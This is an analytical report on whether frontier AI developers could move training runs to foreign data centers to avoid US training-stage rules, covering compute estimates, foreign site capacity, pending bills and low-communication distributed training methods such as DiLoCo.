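# Cost and feasibility of moving a frontier AI training run to a foreign data center

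## What moving a training run abroad involves

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model from data. It lasts weeks to months and yields a set of weights, the numbers the model learns. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The largest runs take place in data centers that draw as much power as small cities, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a survey that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits.

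Some US lawmakers now want rules on how companies develop frontier AI models. A common objection is that the companies will train them in other countries instead. The objection may be right, but it depends on practical claims about chips, electricity, permits and money that can be checked one at a time.

### The parts of a frontier run

A training run is frontier-scale if it is about as large as the largest that any developer is carrying out at the time. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips at once. Each chip works on a slice of the model or the data, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. The chips therefore need a very fast network between them. Chips networked closely enough to work on one training run form a cluster. The same number of chips spread across rented data centers in a dozen cities could not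 work as a cluster without special methods.

A site's size can be measured in IT power or in H100-equivalents. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the site's computing hardware, excluding cooling, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, and is used to compare sites with different chips. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site since mid-2024 has doubled about every ten months in IT power and about every seven months in computing capacity, which implies roughly 40 percent more computing per watt each year. Announced megawatts are therefore a poor guide to how much training a foreign site could support unless it is also known which chips will be installed and when.

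Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts each token better from the ones before it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

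Throughout the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer state (the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight). Hardware in a large cluster fails often, and a checkpoint lets the run resume from the last save. Checkpoints also make relocation conceivable, because a developer can stop a run in one country, copy the checkpoint and restart on chips in another.

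### A reference run

A worked example gives a sense of the quantities. Take a run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, which trains a model with 2 trillion parameters (the individual weights) on 83 trillion tokens of text, and call it the reference run. The three figures fit together through a standard rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (83 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁷

The rule assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those models only that fraction counts.

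An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, but chips in a large run spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the run achieves 40 percent of that speed, the reference run takes about 29 million chip-days, equivalent to 290,000 H100s for 100 days or 100,000 for nine and a half months. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100, including its share of the server around it, the larger cluster needs nearly 400 MW, though a cluster of newer chips would need less.

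Developers seldom publish operation counts for their largest models, so hardware is the best check on whether the reference run is a realistic size. Colossus 1, the site that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in August 2024, started with about 100,000 H100s. If Epoch AI's seven-month doubling has held since then, the largest site had around 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2026. A cluster of that size could finish the reference run in 18 days and could do more than five times as much computation in 100 days. Companies also use their biggest sites for experiments and for serving customers, so this is closer to an upper limit for one site than to an estimate of any actual run. Still, 10²⁷ operations looks like the low end of frontier scale by now. Using a low figure favors the relocation argument, because a foreign site that is too small for the reference run is also too small for any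 larger run.

### What would make a developer want to leave

Companies build data centers abroad for many reasons unrelated to safety law. Regulation gives them another reason mainly when it includes a training-stage rule, a legal requirement that applies while a developer is training a model and not only when it releases one. But moving abroad doesn't avoid the rule if it covers the company wherever it trains or applies when the company sells the model at home.

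The more a rule restricts a developer, the stronger its motive to move a training run abroad. A duty to publish a safety plan would give it little reason to move. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, outlined some more demanding rules in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, for example 70 percent, on serving outside customers, and another share, for example 25 percent, on safety work whose code and outputs they publish. That would leave 5 percent for everything else, including training stronger models. A third would bar companies from using their newest models for AI research until perhaps nine months after training ended. A developer with a large cluster beyond the reach of such rules would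 have a great deal to gain by training there.

The bills before Congress in late 2026 are milder than this, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, has the clearest rule on training. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", of which computing power is the obvious one. The draft also includes an emergency power to halt dangerous models. The sponsors were still taking comments on the legislative text when they published their outline in November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,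 2026). That text will determine whether the limits apply to an American company's cluster in another country.

Hashim and colleagues describe Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, as a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under such a system, a developer that trained in Norway would still need approval if it wanted American customers.

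The third bill is harder to classify as a rule on training or on release. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the reference run. Many of the bill's duties fall due at release, such as a transparency report that developers must publish before or when they deploy a model (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). But the July version would also have let a federal official suspend a model's development, not just its deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. That is a power over training, even if officials rarely used it. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive of the three.

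The July definitions also show how a rule can apply to a company wherever it trains its models. They cover any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or started to train a frontier model, with no condition on where the chips are. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold along with the original run, so a developer could not stay below it by doing one stage at home and the next abroad.

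California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers disclosure and sets no limit on training. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the law's first year. On December 7, 2026, state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium would probably apply to training, but it is still only a bill. If it covered only work done in California, a developer could avoid it by moving the work to Texas.

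### Earlier views of where companies would train

The worry about regulatory flight and the assumption that companies train close to home both predate these bills. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, observed that developers seemed to prefer sites near their main offices. The evidence was thin: OpenAI had apparently trained GPT-3 in Ohio, according to a Reddit thread, and GPT-4 in Iowa. Neither state is near OpenAI's San Francisco offices, so the examples are better evidence of training in the home country than of training near headquarters.

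Abungu and colleagues expected later runs to go farther away, possibly to countries such as India, because training does not need a quick connection to users. They also relied on earlier research that put the minimum for hosting an AI supercomputer at 10 MW and estimated that 325 to 1,400 data centers worldwide met it. But 10 MW supports fewer than 8,000 H100s, which would take about ten years to complete the reference run. The 2023 list of possible host sites is therefore of little use for judging a frontier-scale run now.

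Abungu and colleagues thought American regulation would remain the main way to govern the companies themselves, since their headquarters would probably stay in the United States. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) were more worried that AI work could move to countries with looser oversight. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, they proposed that firms supplying computing power verify their customers and keep records of large workloads, but warned that this would succeed only if many countries adopted it. Their scheme places duties on data center owners, so it leaves a gap wherever an owner falls outside the law, whereas the regulation Abungu and colleagues had in mind applies to developers and can still bind them when they train abroad.

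### Three moves that are easy to confuse

"Training abroad" can mean at least three things: moving a current run to an existing foreign cluster within weeks, placing the developer's next run within a year in foreign capacity that exists or is nearly finished, or spending several years building a foreign site for future runs.

Evidence that a company could make one of these moves is only weak evidence that it could make the others. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is relevant to the slowest move, if builders abroad can match the pace, but not to whether a company could leave next month. Similarly, a developer might find a half-empty cluster overseas and shift one run there quickly, yet have no prospect of the far larger site that its next model will need. Signing a lease for a foreign campus due in 2029 shows that a company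 expects to want the capacity then, not that it could have escaped a rule passed in 2026.

The timing of the rule matters just as much. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary would receive emergency halting powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Eighteen months is ample time to place the next run in foreign capacity that is nearly ready, and it covers most of the time needed to build a new site. Only a move completed within weeks would be fast enough to avoid an emergency order.

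### The premises of the relocation argument

Spelled out, the claim that developers will respond to a training-stage rule by training abroad needs all of the following to be true.

1. A large enough cluster exists abroad and is free. A cluster full of another company's work, or of the developer's own paying customers, is not free in any useful sense.
2. The site has enough electricity for the whole run. For a new site the relevant figure is time to power, the interval from the data center's approval to its first chips running on electricity.
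3. The developer can obtain the chips and any export licence they require. An export licence is government permission to ship controlled chips or technology to a given country or buyer. Here the permission is mostly American, which means that the government whose rule the developer wants to avoid may also control the exit.
4. The developer can move its data and weights, along with the software that runs the training.
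5. The site is secure enough to hold weights that rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to steal.
6. The total cost, including the cost of delay, is lower than the cost of complying at home.

The importance of each premise depends on the kind of move. A move within weeks would use an existing cluster, which already has power and chips, so the second and third premises mostly don't matter and the move depends almost entirely on whether someone will give up the space. A developer that builds from scratch doesn't need anyone to give up space, but it has to compete with other builders for power and chips.

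A move abroad can be judged by three standards. It is physically possible if no engineering constraint rules it out. It is available in time if the developer can get the capacity before the delay defeats the purpose. It is worth doing if the developer ends up better off than it would have been by complying at home. Copying a checkpoint to another continent is easily possible. Moving to a suitable cluster whose tenant has a three-year lease is also physically possible, but the capacity won't be available in time. Even if the cluster is empty, the move may still not be worth making if the rule at home requires little more than paperwork.

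The objection to regulation depends on meeting the third standard, since companies do not relocate merely because they can. But a company with a run already under way may be unable to move it at all, because it would first have to find several hundred thousand idle H100-equivalents in one place outside the United States.

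## Whether foreign clusters are large enough

One site outside the United States and China, the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is large enough on paper for the reference run today. It is much less certain that a developer could get access to it, and its size will soon seem modest.

### The largest sites now

The largest AI data center in the world is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,246 MW of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, a little below the 1.6 million expected for December 2026 if capacity doubles every seven months. The next largest by power are New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, at 824 MW. Abilene has more computing capacity than New Carlisle, at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents compared with 818,000, because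 the two sites use different chips.

These rankings go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed New Carlisle first on November 6, with Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. The estimate for Colossus 2 has since risen by 300 MW, which is nearly two-thirds of the Malaysian campus's power capacity.

Companies seldom publish such figures, so Epoch AI estimates them. According to its *Methodology*, the analysts usually start with satellite images of the cooling equipment. Computing hardware turns its electricity into heat, so the capacity of a building's fans and chillers roughly indicates how much power the hardware can use. The analysts count the units, estimate the capacity of each from a statistical model of hundreds of cooling products, and subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. From seven cooling towers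 at a Google building in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

The analysts then estimate computing capacity from power. If a site's chips are undisclosed, they infer the type from what its owner was buying about three months earlier. They divide the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, to get the number of chips. They then multiply that number by the chip's peak speed and divide by the H100's peak speed to get the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

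Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some early estimates were much less accurate. The model gave an unrealistically high 1.5 GW for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The database also covers only roughly 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller data centers, since large ones attract news coverage and are easy to see from above. Epoch AI also sets a lower size threshold for foreign sites than for American ones. An unlisted foreign site with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents is therefore unlikely, but it is possible because permits are harder to find abroad.

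### Sites outside the United States and China

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, a profile updated in October 2026, lists the Malaysian campus at 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI inferred about half of that capacity. Six buildings with 240 MW and 282,000 H100-equivalents appeared complete in January, when DayOne reported 390 MW in service across its Johor sites. Four more looked mostly finished in April. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and another three for them to reach full capacity, so it estimated that the whole campus would be at full capacity in October.

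The chip type is also uncertain because Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips. It thinks the campus uses H100s and the much newer Nvidia B300. The first two buildings, running by the end of 2024, have 34,000 H100-equivalents on 50 MW. If the rest of the campus had no more computing power per megawatt, the total would be about 320,000 H100-equivalents. This is pessimistic, since few companies would fill a building with H100s in 2026, but it shows how much of the headline figure depends on the chip type.

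Every other known foreign site is either far smaller or unfinished. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle has 84,000 H100-equivalents on 72 MW in Batam, Indonesia. A campus in Sines, Portugal, started with 32,000 in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected that it would have 470,000 by the end of September 2027. The cloud company Nscale owns the chips there, and Microsoft uses them. The largest foreign site under construction is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is likely to own the chips and OpenAI to use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the site will have 1,000 MW and just over 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028.

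The announced projects in the table below come from Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters. Their power figures are the developers' round numbers and may include cooling.

| Country | Site | Status | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya | Operating | 473 MW | 584,000 |
| Indonesia | Oracle Batam | Operating | 72 MW | 84,000 |
| Portugal | Sines | Partly operating | no figure | 32,000, with 470,000 projected for September 2027 |
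| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | Under construction | 1,000 MW in early 2028 | 2,021,000 in early 2028 |
| India | Reliance, Jamnagar | Announced for 2027 | 1,000 MW | uncertain |
| France | Fluidstack campus | Announced for 2028 | 1,000 MW | uncertain |
| South Korea | Southwestern cluster | Announced for 2028 | 3,000 MW | uncertain |
| Saudi Arabia | DataVolt, Neom | Announced, first phase 2028 | 1,500 MW, perhaps by 2031 | uncertain |

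The announced sites deserve little weight in judgments about the next year or two. South Korea has the largest single project in the table. But Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that South Korea, Australia and Italy had no major publicly known concentrations of working AI chips as of June 2026. They expected the gigawatt-scale plans in France and Australia to match, at best, what industry leaders had built years earlier.

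Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone, which then had between 700,000 and 800,000 H100-equivalents. The European sites are spread across several countries, so a developer could use them all for one run only by linking them over long distances.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also describe a 100 MW data center as large but no longer large enough for frontier training. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 100 MW supports about 120,000 H100-equivalents, which would take around nine months to complete the reference run. Many countries could host such a site, but it would be of little use to a developer trying to keep up with competitors at home.

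National totals make the foreign share look larger than the list of sites does. The common claim that the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power dates from May 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that the country had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15 percent. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate based on customs records, summarized in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

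The two estimates use different methods, so the change from 75 to 72 percent isn't evidence that the American share is falling. It may well be rising, since the United States took 78 percent of the capacity added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data.

The customs-based figures leave all other countries with about 18 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in the spring of 2026. That is some 3.6 million, or six times the capacity of Nusajaya. Foreign countries therefore have plenty of AI chips in total, but they mostly lack single sites with a few hundred thousand of the newest ones.

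### How long the reference run would take

The earlier example had chips achieving 40 percent of their peak speed, which for an H100 is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. A team on an unfamiliar site with a mixture of chips might do slightly worse, so 35 percent is a more cautious figure here. With all of Nusajaya at its disposal, a developer would need

10²⁷ ÷ (584,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 57 days

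where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. On the 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 the same run takes about 23 days. A run ten times larger takes about 570 days in Malaysia and 230 in Memphis.

| Site | Reference run | Run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 23 days | 230 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 33 days | 330 days |
| New Carlisle | 41 days | 410 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya | 57 days | 570 days |
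| Oracle Batam | 400 days | 11 years |
| Sines, at its April 2026 size | almost 3 years | 29 years |

If the estimate of Nusajaya's size is off by a factor of 1.4, the reference run could take anywhere from 41 to 80 days. Using only the six buildings that appeared complete in January, it would take about 118 days. The cluster is still large enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations, since even 320,000 H100-equivalents, the pessimistic estimate, would finish it in three and a half months.

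The calculation may also overestimate the training time at every site. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If chips could still achieve 35 percent of the higher peak, the times would halve, to about 28 days at Nusajaya in Malaysia and 11 at Colossus 2. The ratio between the sites would stay the same, and that may be what matters to a company racing its competitors. A run designed to take 100 days on Colossus 2 would take more than 250 days at Nusajaya.

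Relocation is more feasible because a run need not fill a whole site. To finish the reference run in 100 days, a developer would need about 334,000 H100-equivalents, or 57 percent of Nusajaya. Over six months, a third of the campus would be enough. The developer might therefore have to displace only the tenants with the best chips.

### Whether a developer could get the capacity

A move within weeks depends on someone giving up a cluster, and it is unclear who could do that at Nusajaya. DayOne puts up the buildings, but the owner and users of the chips are unknown. Oracle may be a tenant, since it reportedly leases DayOne's buildings in Indonesia. Chinese companies may also be tenants. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online essay, describes China as renting, or about to rent, a sizable amount of capacity in Malaysia, though this is weak evidence about this particular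 campus. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings and equipment cost roughly $18 billion, and whoever paid for them presumably had a use for them.

The wider market has little spare capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the five best-resourced AI developers had used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest was serving cloud customers, smaller AI companies and social media recommendation systems, among other uses. Supply was so tight that the price of an hour of chip time had risen about 30 percent during 2026.

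A developer can nonetheless rent a large existing cluster. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. This is the best available precedent for obtaining existing frontier-scale capacity, and it shows that even a competitor can be persuaded to rent out its cluster if the price is high enough. But the owner had a much larger site to fall back on, and both sites are in Memphis. No comparable deal abroad is publicly known.

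A legal rule would make the search for a foreign cluster harder, because it would probably apply to all the leading American developers at once. If five of them each wanted to do a reference run on Nusajaya and took turns, the last would finish after about nine and a half months. If they bid against one another, the owner could charge a very high price. One available foreign cluster might let one company escape a rule while the others stayed in the United States.

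How easily a developer could move its next run abroad, a year from now, depends a great deal on whether it has already reserved some of the unfinished capacity. OpenAI is the intended user of the Abu Dhabi site, and Microsoft is the intended user of the one in Sines. Neither would have to outbid anyone for that space, but each would have to give up whatever else it had planned to do with it. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data showed no foreign site with Anthropic, Google or Meta as a known user.

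The campus may also contain several clusters. Epoch AI groups buildings into one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator. The buildings do not have to share a network, and different tenants' chips would normally be on separate networks. If only the four newest buildings at Nusajaya form a single cluster, the developer has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and the reference run takes 110 days. That is still feasible, but a run ten times larger would take three years.

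Even an available, well-networked cluster abroad may be used or run by companies from another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since many companies rent capacity remotely. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56 percent.

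Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and they could not identify an operator for a quarter of the AI projects' value. Their data also ends in 2024, before G42 and its American partners announced the Abu Dhabi campus, so the share could be quite different now. But the pattern is a problem for a developer that wants to avoid American law, because American cloud companies often control the foreign sites that it could rent most easily. Congress could require those companies to report a large training run or refuse to host it. DayOne is based in Singapore, which makes its buildings at Nusajaya harder for the US government to regulate, but that protection is much weaker if an American company owns the chips inside.

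### How quickly a foreign site falls behind

The Nusajaya campus in Malaysia has about 40 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI does not project any further growth at Nusajaya. If the record capacity for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, Nusajaya will have 20 percent of it in July 2027 and 10 percent in February 2028. The record for power doubles every ten months, so Nusajaya's share of it would fall more slowly, from 38 percent now to 19 percent in October 2027.

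New chips would be a partial remedy. If computing per watt keeps improving by roughly 40 percent a year, they would about double the campus's present capacity after two years without any extra electricity, but the record would have grown almost elevenfold by then.

Suppose a developer will not accept a run longer than 100 days. The reference run takes 57 days at Nusajaya, so the campus could handle a run 1.75 times as large. If frontier runs grow as fast as the largest sites, they will pass that limit in less than six months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a faster growth rate for the runs themselves, four to five times a year, at which they would reach the limit in four to five months. A developer that signed a lease today for a run starting next summer could find the site too small by then.

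The size of the largest data center may not keep doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from the present size of Colossus 2 to more than 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but the largest site in Epoch AI's mid-2026 projections for that date was Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, at 3.7 million. Slower growth would keep foreign sites useful for longer, especially the one in Abu Dhabi. With 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, it would have a little over half of Hyperion's capacity and could complete a run ten times the size of the reference run in about 165 days. Until then, a developer doing a run of that size abroad would probably have to spread it over several sites.

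## Splitting one run across several sites

A developer that cannot find a large enough cluster abroad could link several smaller ones, or link a foreign site to one at home. Ordinary training methods need such fast links that the developer would probably have to build or lease dedicated fiber. Newer methods could work over a good business internet connection, but the published tests of them are far smaller than frontier runs. There are also few large foreign sites to link at present.

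### Why ordinary training needs a fast network

In each step of pretraining, the training software divides a batch of text among groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. Each group runs its share of the text through the model and works backward from the prediction errors to compute a gradient. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing which way and how far to adjust that weight. The groups average their gradients, and each applies the average to its copy, which keeps the copies identical. The next step can't start until this update is done, so a slow link between two groups leaves the chips at both ends idle.

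Chips within a group split the work of single layers and even single calculations, so they exchange data far more often than separate groups do. Traffic within a group has to stay inside one site, but groups can average their gradients across longer distances.

The gradient of the reference run has 2 trillion numbers. At 16 bits each, that is

2 × 10¹² × 16 = 3.2 × 10¹³ bits

or 32 terabits, which each of two sites must send to the other in every step.

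Larger batches mean fewer steps, and so fewer exchanges between sites, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves the gradient. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts that size at 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens, and assumes that it grows with the square root of the amount of text. By that rule, the limit for the reference run is about 220 million tokens per batch, and the run would take about 370,000 steps. To finish in 100 days, it could spend at most 23 seconds on each step.

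If the developer accepts a 5 percent slowdown and the chips sit idle during the exchange, the exchange has to finish in 1.2 seconds, and the link must carry about 27 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction. But a site can send the first parts of the gradient while it is still calculating the rest. With perfect overlap, the exchange could take the full 23 seconds, and 1.4 Tbps would be enough. A real system would need a capacity between these two figures.

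The distance between sites adds little time to a training step. A signal in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a round trip between Memphis and Johor Bahru takes roughly 0.2 seconds, allowing for detours in the cable route, which is less than 1 percent of a step. Cable capacity is the harder problem. MAREA, a transatlantic cable, can carry 200 Tbps, so a run that needed 27 Tbps would use about a seventh of it.

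On land, a developer can bury as much fiber as it wants. Epoch AI estimated that a 4,800 km network joining 23 American sites, with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. But that estimate is for fiber buried along highways. To cross an ocean, a developer in a hurry would have to lease capacity on existing cables.

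These figures could also be too low for many current models, because the gradient covers every parameter, including those a sparse model doesn't use on most tokens. The model in Epoch AI's example has 18 times as many parameters as it uses on any one token. If the reference run's 2 trillion parameters were only those used on each token, the same ratio would raise the required bandwidth to 25 Tbps, even with perfect overlap.

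### Training with fewer exchanges

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that lets each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. All sites start from the same weights, θ. Site *m* trains on its own share of the text and ends up with different weights, θₘ. The sites then average their changes:

Δ = average over all sites of (θ − θₘ)

A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient to update θ, and every site resumes training from the result. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the method, matched the quality of ordinary training with eight groups of chips and 500 times less communication.

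A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times while training continues. It also compresses each value to 4 bits. The sites still have to keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that constraint. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, allows a short grace period for slower ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others carry on. This would be useful to a developer splitting a run across foreign sites with different chips. In one test with two types of Google chip, the slower groups trailed the fastest by 18 percent before the researchers added further variation. The model's benchmark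 scores were about the same as when every group waited for the others.

The table applies these methods to the reference run on two sites, with 23 seconds per step. The DiLoCo rows assume the exchange is spread evenly over the interval.

| Method | Data sent each way | Time available | Link speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no overlap | 32 terabits | 1.2 seconds | 27 Tbps |
| Ordinary training, perfect overlap | 32 terabits | 23 seconds | 1.4 Tbps |
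| DiLoCo, 24 local steps, 16 bits per value | 32 terabits | 9 minutes | 57 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, 24 local steps, 4 bits per value | 8 terabits | 9 minutes | 14 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, 500 local steps, 4 bits per value | 8 terabits | 3.2 hours | 0.7 Gbps |

An enterprise internet connection typically carries about 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), so a few would be enough for any DiLoCo row except perhaps the first.

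### What the experiments found

In the best published test of ordinary training over a long distance, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half near Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. The chips in each data center first combined their gradients locally, so only the combined result had to cross the long link. Training ran at over 96 percent of its single-site speed. Since the sites still averaged their gradients at every step, there was no reason to expect a loss of quality. The model had a sixth of the reference run's parameters, but the test used only about 1 percent of the chips that the reference run would need to finish in 100 days.

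Tests of low-communication training have been much smaller than the reference run. In their longest run, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with eight groups of chips. The reference run is more than 30,000 times larger. Their model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the method needs 0.84 Gbps across eight data centers, while ordinary training needs 198 Gbps. The paper's figures for millions of chips come from simulated hardware failures, because the team used only about a thousand real chips.

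Startups have trained models by pooling chips over the public internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, this way. Contributors' machines trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such pretraining runs had used at most 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,700 times fewer than the reference run. Such runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, and even if they kept up that pace in 2026, the largest would still be about 80 times smaller than the reference run.

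Researchers disagree somewhat over how much DiLoCo reduces a model's quality. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that a developer using eight sites instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computation for the same result. If each doubling of sites multiplies the computation needed by the same factor, two sites need about 14 percent more than one, and three need about 24 percent more. Douillard, Rush and colleagues saw almost no loss with eight groups and report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models get larger. But benchmark averages are noisy and could hide a modest loss. It seems prudent to assume that the loss exists until someone tests the method on a much larger model.

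It is also uncertain how far the updates can be compressed. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over long-distance fiber. A tiny network trained until it stopped improving needed about 5 bits per value, while a 70-million-parameter language model tolerated 1 bit early in its training. No one has measured what a language model needs late in training, when the remaining improvements are small and presumably easier to spoil. The answer would matter little for relocation, because even if the reference run needed all 16 bits, two sites exchanging updates every 24 steps would need 57 Gbps, a tiny fraction of an undersea cable's capacity.

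### How companies link their own sites

Large developers have trained across several sites for years. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in multiple data centers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of one company coordinating a run across many sites. These runs were much larger than any DiLoCo experiment, but they provide little evidence about intercontinental training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that it isn't clear how many sites Google used or how far apart they were.

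Microsoft has gone furthest in building a network for splitting a run across sites. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fiber network that connects its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta to each other and to older supercomputers. The company added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". The network also lets Microsoft assign different kinds of work to different sites, so it doesn't prove that the company spreads a single pretraining run across both Fairwater sites. ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026) reports that the Wisconsin site was officially in operation by June 2026.

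Smaller companies can now buy something similar over short distances. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a commercial service joining two data centers 83 km apart. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the service's capacity as 136 Tbps, five times what the reference run needs without any overlap. Two foreign sites in the same region could act almost as one cluster if the fiber between them were available.

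Examples that cross a border are much smaller. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes a test setup that joined Nvidia chips in Quebec to AMD chips in Atlanta and managed both from Frankfurt. It is evidence that the software can handle this arrangement at a small scale.

### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

In reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers and others use the scored answers to update the weights. The chips that generate answers need a recent copy of the weights and send back text, but they don't need to average anything with one another.

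A copy of the reference model's weights is 16 terabits at 8 bits per parameter, so sending a new copy every half hour takes about 9 Gbps. The answers are much smaller, at about 0.3 terabits for 10 billion tokens of 4 bytes each. The chips that generate the answers don't have to wait for the newest weights, since developers often let them use a version two to five updates old.

A site that only generates answers can also be small. Each rack in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers has 72 chips and more than 14 terabytes of shared memory, and the reference model takes up 2 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. One rack could therefore run the model, and a developer could add racks wherever they were available.

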